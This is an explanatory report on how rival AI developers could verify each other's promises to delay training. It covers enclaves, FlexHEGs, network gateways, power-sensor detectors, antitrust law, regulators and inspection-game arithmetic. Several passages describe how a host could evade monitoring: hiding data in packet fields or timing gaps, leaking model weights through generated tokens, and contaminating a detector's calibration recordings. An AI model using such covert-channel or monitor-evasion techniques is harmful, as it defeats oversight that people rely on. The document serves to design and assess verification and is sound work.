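*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that enclaves also make both sides depend on the company that designed the processor. Baker and colleagues give several reasons for caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but not those in the physical circuits. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

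Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. These are mathematical proofs that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check them without seeing the underlying data. But they are still computationally demanding and hard to use at the scale of large training runs, according to *OVIG*.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the sensitive work in a mutually verified data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. B's own data centres would produce hashes of everything they did, and B would later supply the underlying files to the shared site. A program there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, check them against the rules and release only the result. The hashes could come from the enclave features on some of today's AI chips, or from new hardware that seals all the traffic on a data centre's network. An agreement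 could use both, so that B would have to defeat two quite different systems.

Two parties that distrust each other could share such a site by dividing control of it. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies, secures and operates the computers, and so can make sure that nobody tampers with them. The host controls the surrounding space, and can search people as they leave and block radio signals so that the inspector can't get secrets out.

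This would give rivals a neutral site without requiring a neutral party to run it. Software at the site could even determine whether a party had breached a rule, if the parties could write that rule as a program. "No pretraining before January" may be precise enough for that, but Anthropic's exemption for safety research during its 14-day bar probably is not.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could go further and prevent some breaches. A second processor beside the AI chip would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what such a device might help a company prove, including how much computing it used, which data it trained on and that it did not carry out certain operations. If someone tried to break into the device, it would destroy its secret keys, if necessary by permanently blowing fuses.

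Early FlexHEG proposals also emphasised hardware that blocks forbidden work. This would provide a little enforcement without a neutral enforcer, but anyone who gained control of the blocking mechanism could shut down a competitor's business. Requiring several parties to approve any restriction would reduce this danger, though it might let one of them block a justified penalty.

### Who builds the device?

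If the inspector brings a power sensor to B's data centre, B cannot tell whether the sensor also contains a radio transmitter or a switch that could damage the chips. If B builds the sensor instead, the inspector cannot tell whether it will falsely report ordinary customer traffic while the chips train a new model. Buying the sensor from a third company helps only if both sides trust that company and everyone who supplies it.

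The obvious remedy is to design the device together. Baker and colleagues suggest that every party use the same design, as simple as possible and open to inspection, so that each side's experts can look for hidden functions. They also suggest physically limiting how much data the device can send. This approach assumes that the experts can notice a well-hidden flaw and that the factory builds the device to the agreed design.

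To check the factory's work, the host could choose some of the finished devices at random and take them apart. If the inspector supplies 100 sensors and ten contain a transmitter, destroying 20 gives the host about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the inspector needs only one doctored sensor, the chance of finding it falls to 20%. Random tear-downs work best against cheating that requires many corrupted devices, and are much weaker when the target is a single device that guards the main network connection.

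Tear-downs also depend on a doctored device looking different once it is open. Harack and colleagues say it is infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that any method that could do so would destroy it. In April 2026 Ilhan and colleagues reviewed ways of checking chips during design and manufacture. They concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). But monitoring devices needn't be as fast as AI chips, so the parties could make them together in an older type of factory, where the technology is simpler and less secret.

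Once the device is in B's building, the inspector has to worry that B will tamper with it. Tamper-evident cases, cameras and repeat visits would help, as long as B cannot open and reclose a case without leaving a mark.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Their design puts a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world, with parts from each side used to check the other's. The inspector's part computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out along a separate optical cable. A splitter on that cable, which only divides the beam of light, gives the host a copy, so the host can confirm that only the correct hashes are leaving. The host also controls a part that releases the hashes at regular intervals, because the inspector's processor could otherwise signal by varying the gaps between them. A second splitter lets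 the inspector confirm that the host has not changed the hashes on the way.

The host could also hide messages in the parts of data packets that have to be unpredictable for security, such as connection numbers. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites these values with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side seals a number before either reveals its own, so neither can control the combined result. The gateway then compares the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the host's number is 0110 and the inspector's is 1011, the result is 1101.

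All of this assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Even then, a host could hide data in the AI's answers to customers, at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), because an inspector cannot yet reproduce those answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

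The gateway also monitors only what enters and leaves the data centre. B could start training early and keep the new model inside until the six weeks were over, though it would then have to explain how it had finished a model so quickly. Taps on the cables between the chips would be a more direct check.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Hashes and digital signatures are widely used across the internet, and some leading AI chips have enclave features that companies can switch on now. But nobody has combined them into a system that can verify a rival's training. In their 2025 report, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years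 to spread.

Power sensors have produced some of the most encouraging recent results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted work (answering prompts or sitting idle), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work in a test, the detector caught all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

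Detectors built from examples of forbidden training can perform poorly on disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson cites a detector by Rahman and Tajdari that was 98% accurate overall but caught only 43% of training under one such disguise. A detector based only on the permitted work avoids this problem because its designers don't have to anticipate how the host will cheat.

However, the inspector has to record the permitted work on the host's own chips, and the host can contaminate the recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds) to the 340 samples (about half an hour) that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one type of hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught an undisguised training run, so neither check revealed the fault. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small model, far from the scale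 of a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the simulated host did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

Prototypes also exist for training records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a system in which an AI provider's customers re-run recorded blocks of work inside an enclave and compare the results with stored hashes, allowing for small numerical differences. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept that signs and hashes the records of a training job so that an outsider can check them, but so far it handles only models for tables and images. Neither is close to checking the pretraining of a leading model.

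The gateway, full FlexHEGs and the mutually verified data centre are all still proposals. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of the gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, enough to buy fewer than 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

If rivals wanted certainty before any of this is ready, they could turn chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this wherever other methods cannot give enough assurance. Inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that the chips stay off. A company could hardly accept this for the chips that serve its customers, but it might for a cluster reserved for its next training run.

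### From states to companies

Baker and colleagues want methods that would work even if a government ordered chip designers, factories, cloud providers and AI developers to cheat together. Rival companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have an easier problem in this respect, because they don't usually need to worry about a conspiracy on that scale. If both trust Nvidia's enclaves, they can avoid much of the argument over who builds the device. This wouldn't work as well for Google, which designs its own AI chips and would partly be vouching for itself.

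Companies cannot make chip factories keep a directory of buyers, and they cannot lawfully spy on each other as states do. They often rent their computing power, sometimes from a competitor. In its GPT-4 paper, OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud business for designing and managing the infrastructure behind the model's training, and Microsoft also develops AI models. A directory of chip owners would list those chips under Microsoft, so an inspector would need to know who used each chip and when.

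A developer's computing use could be easier to find out if it rents its chips. A cloud provider has to know how many chips each customer is using to bill them, so an outside company already has a rough record of the developer's computing. But a developer can spread its work among several providers, and the count would be complete only if all of them reported.

The provider is also a third party to the dispute over devices. It physically controls the machines, so it could tamper with a sensor to help or harm its customer, and it may not want an inspector's equipment in a building that serves other customers. Enclaves help with part of this. They are most often used to let customers run programs in the cloud without exposing them to the provider, so a provider that is also a competitor could count the chips it rents out without seeing the model on them.

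An inspector who finds a breach on rented chips still has to work out who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report suspicious use. A prompt report would point to the customer, while silence would suggest that the provider was involved. Suspecting a provider for its silence seems fair only if it could have noticed the breach, which is less likely when an enclave hides the customer's work.

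Physical evidence also suits some promises much better than others. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so the methods are well suited to verifying a delay in pretraining a leading model. They don't suit Anthropic's 14-day bar, because a developer could break it with a few requests that use electricity in much the same way as any others.

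Companies could start the record-keeping without waiting for new hardware. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible developers publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs, help each other check them, build shared clusters and let nonprofits practise inspecting chips. Published hashes would stop a company from rewriting its records later undetected, which would make embedded evaluators more useful. If Anthropic published a hash of its cluster schedules and usage logs every week, METR's staff could confirm in January that the logs they were given matched the ones hashed in December. The hashes would not show that a company had done no other training.

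## The case for a public authority instead

Suppose METR compared Anthropic's cluster schedules with published hashes in January and found that a pretraining run had started in December. METR could report this, and customers and investors might react, but neither METR nor OpenAI could stop the run or fine Anthropic. Some critics want a public authority to oversee such commitments instead. Some of them think that monitoring achieves little unless penalties follow. Others think that rivals who agree to slow down and watch each other are forming a cartel.

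### Monitoring without penalties

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei means what he says. He objects to the comparison with bank examiners, who are backed by the government and the threat of large fines. Karpf argues that this sort of monitoring doesn't work without that force. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

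Karpf compares the evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The example only partly supports him, because the law already required Enron to have outside audits and regulators could punish false accounts. Andersen's problem was that it earned large fees from the company it was checking. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Enron suggests that penalties for the company may not be enough, and that somebody also has to supervise the monitor.

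Amodei agrees with Karpf that law is needed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all the leading US companies the "most effective method of pacing" because it would also bind those that refuse to cooperate. In June he had already written that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Anthropic's proposals that month would let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration keeps unsafe aircraft from flying, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In his November essay, Amodei asked for regulators who could also block training and internal use. An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. His reason, according to Diario TI, is that a single company that doesn't comply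 could endanger the public.

The two men mainly disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to impose practices Anthropic has already adopted, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, use its existing powers more aggressively.

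### The cartel objection

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by charging more or producing less. *The American Conservative* argues that pacing would create one. Leading AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. The savings could be large. OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion this year, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

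On this view, even the evaluators serve the cartel. *The American Conservative* compares them to the published freight rates that American railway companies once lobbied for, which stopped any company from secretly undercutting the others. An evaluator who confirms that no developer has started training early would reassure the cartel's members in much the same way.

The argument holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere about safety, because a sincere proposal could still enrich his company. Economists call this overlap of moral and financial motives "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and the bootleggers who supported them because they made money from illegal sales.

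Critics on the left are also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They don't reject safety talks altogether, but want them carefully structured until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. This weakens the claim that it would crush start-ups, although a start-up that reached the frontier would have to meet all the requirements. *The American Conservative* finds such thresholds unconvincing. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan also exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees.

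David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argues that the companies should simply slow down on their own. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is growing. He adds that they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so caution is also in their commercial interest. This is a fair challenge to any company that says it cannot wait. But even if the two have little to fear from smaller companies, each can still lose to the other. Sacks seems to recognise this when he writes that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement.

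### How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

- Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the benefits of an agreement for competition against the harm. Most agreements between competitors get this treatment.
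- Some agreements are illegal per se ("in itself"). The court asks whether the competitors made the agreement and doesn't consider their reasons. Price fixing belongs in this category, and so do agreements to restrict output.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead explains why a coordinated pause might fall into the second category. Such a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which a court could see as restricting output.

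Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried to justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

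Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that the case could last for years and that, if the company lost, it would owe three times the damage it had caused. Class actions could follow, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

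Rivals can also face antitrust liability without promising to restrict anything. Exchanging sensitive information, such as prices, costs or plans, may make it easier for them to stop competing without saying so. Courts usually judge these exchanges under the rule of reason.

A company that wants some certainty in advance can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Courts may find the department's view persuasive, but the letter doesn't bind them or prevent private lawsuits. Only Congress can remove the risk, by passing an antitrust exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as only partial for companies that want to coordinate their pace.

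### Three arrangements under the law

Sharing safety findings is the easiest form of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. In a 2014 joint statement, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If A discovers that a certain prompt makes models help with cyberattacks, it can probably warn B on the same basis. The warning becomes riskier if it reveals how capable A's unreleased model is or when A plans to sell it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing information about capabilities, release timing and training investment as much closer to an antitrust violation.

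A common evaluator is also fairly safe if A and B each hire it separately and decide for themselves how to respond to its findings. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI on roughly those terms. The risk grows if the evaluator passes information between them. Suppose METR told A privately that B had not started its next training run. That would settle the rumour that worried A, but it would also reveal a competitor's plans. Publishing the answer would look less like collusion, although a court could still treat it as part of an agreement if A and B had arranged it together. If the evaluator could also order both companies to pause, a failed test at A would stop work at B, and Felstead thinks this would still function much like a joint restriction.

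A signed agreement to delay training by six weeks is the hardest to defend. A and B could argue that they have only postponed a stage of research, and that customers can still buy all their existing products. They could also present the delay as a small part of a joint safety project, hoping that a court would apply the rule of reason. But Holland & Knight warn that a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

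The law therefore discourages verification. Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify each other, checks, and consequences for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A lawyer trying to protect A and B might advise them to announce their delays separately and put nothing in writing. That would reduce the legal risk, but neither company could then hold the other to its promise.

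Companies may be sued even if they make their announcements separately. By the end of September, leading AI developers had been sued over alleged coordination to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that a frontier developer stop training and deploying a model if it discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities in it. All other frontier developers would then stop work on similar models until somebody had investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead has since considered how each would fare under antitrust law.

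| Version | Who monitors | What a developer risks by carrying on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties set by contract | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | Breaking its contract with the auditor | Lower, but still significant |
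| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | Largely gone |

Alaga and Schuett preferred the mutual auditor among the versions that seemed achievable. At the time, they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have given METR the power to trigger a pause at the other.

They also saw a weakness in contractual penalties. A developer could ignore the pause and pay the fine, and courts in many countries would struggle to force it to stop. If companies had different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

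A legal requirement largely solves the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. People who support pacing and people who fear cartels could therefore, in principle, support the same statute, but getting one passed is difficult.

### The argument over an exemption

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he is suspicious when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. He called this "moat-digging", though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

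Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing law covers dangerous products and has no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Department of Justice, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The department's current antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern and was reportedly considering new guidance.

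Companies disagree about what they need. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk with them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

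Part of the dispute comes from treating safety discussions and coordinated slowdowns as the same thing. Lehane and Kanter may well be right that companies can discuss safety under existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But neither point shows that A and B could lawfully agree to delay training. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is a much bigger request than permission to discuss safety.

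The government could help without granting an antitrust waiver. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidelines could specify when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead also suggested that Congress create safe harbours for safety work, possibly modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Lawmakers have been wary of a waiver so far, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

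### Powers that governments already have

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already lets the state punish some broken promises. As enacted in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

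If Anthropic wrote its 14-day ban on using new models for capabilities research into that framework, California could fine it for breaking the ban. But Anthropic could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons. And a $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company that was expected to be valued at more than $2 trillion when it went public, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

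SB 53 is mainly a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, and the Illinois law adds audits. A company can't end a statutory audit after an unwelcome report, as it could end a review by METR. But statutory audits check only what the statute covers, and a state law on safety practices doesn't forbid a company from starting a training run in December.

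The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But these powers mostly cover models on the European market, so they may not reach an American company that starts pretraining early.

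A regulator also has to find out about incidents. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious ones, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty over what companies have to report may partly explain this.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. A proposed federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out two gaps: CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore provide very little protection.

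An industry standards body would be a compromise between public and private control. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet to set standards, and such a body could at least give evaluators a common definition of a breach. Alaga and Schuett's stronger suggestion, made in 2023, was that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, could make pausing a condition of membership. But a company facing discipline could leave unless the law required membership.

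Companies can also use a standards body against their competitors. As aicentral observes, a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model can pass it. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later ruled that the antitrust laws applied to the steel conduit makers.

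### Slow, national and open to capture

Amodei and Felstead both want legislation, but Felstead considers action by Congress the least likely solution in the near term. Even after a law passes, officials need time to make it work. A year after California enacted SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising the state on which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over that year. Evaluators can start work as soon as a company lets them in, which is a good reason to use them while governments prepare something stronger.

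An American authority would also have no power over a Chinese developer that doesn't operate in the United States, and it could hardly claim to have no stake in the contest between the two countries. *The New Indian Express* points out that Amodei, in his September essay, asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. A Chinese company would have little reason to accept an American regulator's finding that it had broken a promise. American companies might be similarly suspicious of a large European fine.

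A US regulator would come much closer to being a neutral enforcer between Anthropic and OpenAI, but the government is also a customer. *The American Conservative* argues that as officials rely more on AI, especially for the military, they will have stronger reasons to protect their suppliers from setbacks.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. *Townhall* gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. AI regulators would have to recruit from a small group of experts who often move between government, nonprofits and AI companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency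 Services. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but an agency that hired such people would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

A regulator can also fail by not using its powers. Federal Reserve supervisors had the legal authority that METR lacks, but the Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that they had identified serious problems at the bank and had not forced it to fix them quickly enough.

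*Townhall* would rely more on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause and doesn't need a specialised agency that the industry could capture. Amodei now says that companies should remain liable even if they comply with new regulations. But liability requires harm, and a training run that starts three weeks early may harm nobody except the competitor that kept the agreement. If that competitor sued, it would first have to persuade the court that the agreement was legal.

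## When a breach can be detected

Before anyone can judge or punish a breach, someone has to notice it. That is realistic only under five conditions:

- The rule covers an act that someone could observe. Starting a training run is an act with a date, whereas "taking safety seriously" is not.
- The breach leaves a trace that the company cannot erase or fake, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings.
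- Someone looks often enough, and in enough places, to find the trace.
- Honest conduct seldom leaves the same trace.
- The evidence arrives before the breach has paid off.

A promise that fails one of these conditions is hard to verify even if it meets the others. For example, satellites can photograph a data centre every day, but a data centre running a model for customers looks much the same from above as one training a new model.

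Careful drafting can make a breach easier to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that a party with something to hide may refuse to cooperate with inspectors. An agreement can make that refusal a breach, and the other parties can presume that it hides a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Suppose company B, which promised to delay its next big training run by six weeks, had also promised to hand over its job logs (records of which programs ran on which chips) within two days of a request. Company A might never catch B training early, but it would notice if the logs didn't arrive.

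### How often and how widely to look

The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a breach within a stated period. If a monitor has a 5% chance each week of noticing that B has started early, its chance of missing a six-week breach is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so it catches only about 26% of such breaches. To catch 90% of them, it would need a weekly chance of about 32%. For a two-week promise, such as Anthropic's 14-day bar on using new models for capabilities research, it would need about 68%.

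A may still have time to respond after the promised delay ends, because an unfinished model is of little use to B. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, so evidence that arrives in week ten would still let A respond before B has a finished model. Over 15 weeks, a monitor with the same 5% weekly chance would catch the early start 54% of the time. But a researcher who breaks the 14-day bar could have a useful result the same afternoon.

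These figures assume that the monitor has an independent chance of detecting the run each week. If it misses the run because it can't see the right log, monitoring for longer won't help.

Similar arithmetic applies to site inspections. Suppose B has 20 data centres and is breaking the rule at two of them, and inspectors visit five at random. The chance that both are among the 15 they don't visit is (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%, so the inspectors have a 45% chance of finding at least one. They would need 14 visits to get above 90% in a single round. If they instead pick five of the 20 at random each week for six weeks, their chance rises to 97%, as long as B can't move the work before they arrive. But inspectors choosing from B's list won't find a 21st data centre that B left off it.

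### When most alarms are false

A monitor can also report a breach where there isn't one. Suppose that 1 in 100 companies cheats, and that a test flags 90% of the companies that cheat but also 5% of the honest ones. If inspectors test 1,000 companies, they will flag nine of the ten that cheat and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged companies will have cheated.

A monitor who checks five frontier developers every week makes 260 checks a year. If a breach is under way in 1 check out of 100, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will produce about 13 false alarms a year. A company that started its own training run after each alarm would usually be breaking the agreement in response to a breach that hadn't happened.

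Inspectors can run a second test before accusing anyone. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 77% of double alarms are correct. But requiring both alarms means missing 19% of breaches instead of 10%, and it is hard to find two tests whose mistakes are unrelated. For example, an unusual job for a customer could trigger false alarms from two power sensors at once.

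The result also depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 1 company in 5 cheats, 82% of single alarms are right. Someone who expects rivals to cheat could therefore reasonably act on an alarm that a more trusting person would ignore, even if they agree on the test's accuracy.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of chips grows. Kimpson tested a current sensor on a single chip, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, and a real system would look for patterns across many chips. But it would still have to be far more selective than a detector for a single chip.

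### Why inspections must be unpredictable

An inspector who can't look all the time has to decide when to look. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this decision for arms control. The simplest version of his inspection game has two periods, and the inspector can inspect in only one of them. The other side, here a company, can break the rule at most once, and it knows after the first period whether the inspector came. The inspector scores 1 for catching a breach, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is no breach. The company's score is the negative of the inspector's.

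An inspector who always comes in the first period will lose, scoring −1, because the company will wait and break the rule in the second. Always coming in the second period leads to the same score.

The table gives the inspector's score for each combination of choices in the first period, assuming that both sides play sensibly afterwards.

| | Company complies in period 1 | Company breaks the rule in period 1 |
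|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects in period 1** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has used up the only inspection, so the company can safely break the rule in period 2. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector is certain to inspect in period 2, so the company follows the rule.

Now let the inspector inspect in period 1 with probability *p*. If the company complies at first, the inspector's average score is −*p*. If it breaks the rule straight away, the average is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The inspector doesn't know which the company will do, and so does best by making the two equal:

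−*p* = 2*p* − 1, which gives *p* = 1/3

The inspector should therefore inspect in the first period one time in three, chosen at random, which gives an average score of −1/3. The company's best reply is also to choose at random, breaking the rule in the first period one time in three. When both play this way, the inspector catches a breach in one case out of nine and misses a breach in four, and the company complies throughout in the other four.

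Unpredictability raises the inspector's score from −1 to −1/3, but it doesn't make up for too few inspections. Over six weekly periods, the score is −5/7 with one inspection and −5/21 with three.

Hiding the inspection also helps. If the company couldn't tell whether the inspector had already looked, the inspector could choose between the two periods by coin toss and raise the average score to 0. An embedded evaluator who can read job logs without telling anyone has this advantage. The evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot probably lacked it, because they had an escort and used OpenAI's devices.

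Dresher's game is simpler than real life. Every inspection catches any breach under way, there are no false alarms, and the company loses as much from a detected breach as it gains from an undetected one.

### Which promises are easiest to check

Companies' promises vary widely in how much evidence a breach would leave and who would have it. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to check.

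| Promise | Traces of a breach | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a release | The product itself, its price list, published test scores | Customers and the public |
| Delay a large training run | Job logs, power use, chip purchases, cloud records, satellite images | The company, electricity suppliers, chip sellers, cloud hosts, satellite operators |
| Limit internal use of a model | Logs of who used the model and for what | The company, and any evaluators it lets in |
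| Limit algorithmic research | Code, small experiments, what staff know; later, better models | The company; the public sees only the results |

A company can hardly release a model to the public in secret. Tech Trenches dates Anthropic's latest releases to the day (22 September for Opus 5.5, 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2). A release to a few selected customers is harder to detect, though each customer is another organisation that knows about it.

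A commitment to delay a large training run comes next, because such a run needs many chips for a long time. Chip sellers know what the company bought, cloud hosts know what it rented, and electricity suppliers know how much power each site uses. Satellite operators have pictures of the buildings and their cooling equipment, although Baker and colleagues treat the pictures as a supplement to stronger evidence.

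Most of these outside records measure a company's capacity, but B's promise is about how it uses that capacity. B will probably use its chips during the six weeks to serve customers or train its existing models further, so its electricity use may look much the same whether or not it keeps the promise. Its chip purchases are even less informative, because B would buy the same chips for a run in January as for one in December. A cloud host might notice B taking over a large block of connected chips in December, but only B's job logs would show what the block was for. Outside records are better for checking whether the logs are complete. If the logs cover 80,000 chips and the seller delivered 100,000, B needs to explain the missing 20,000.

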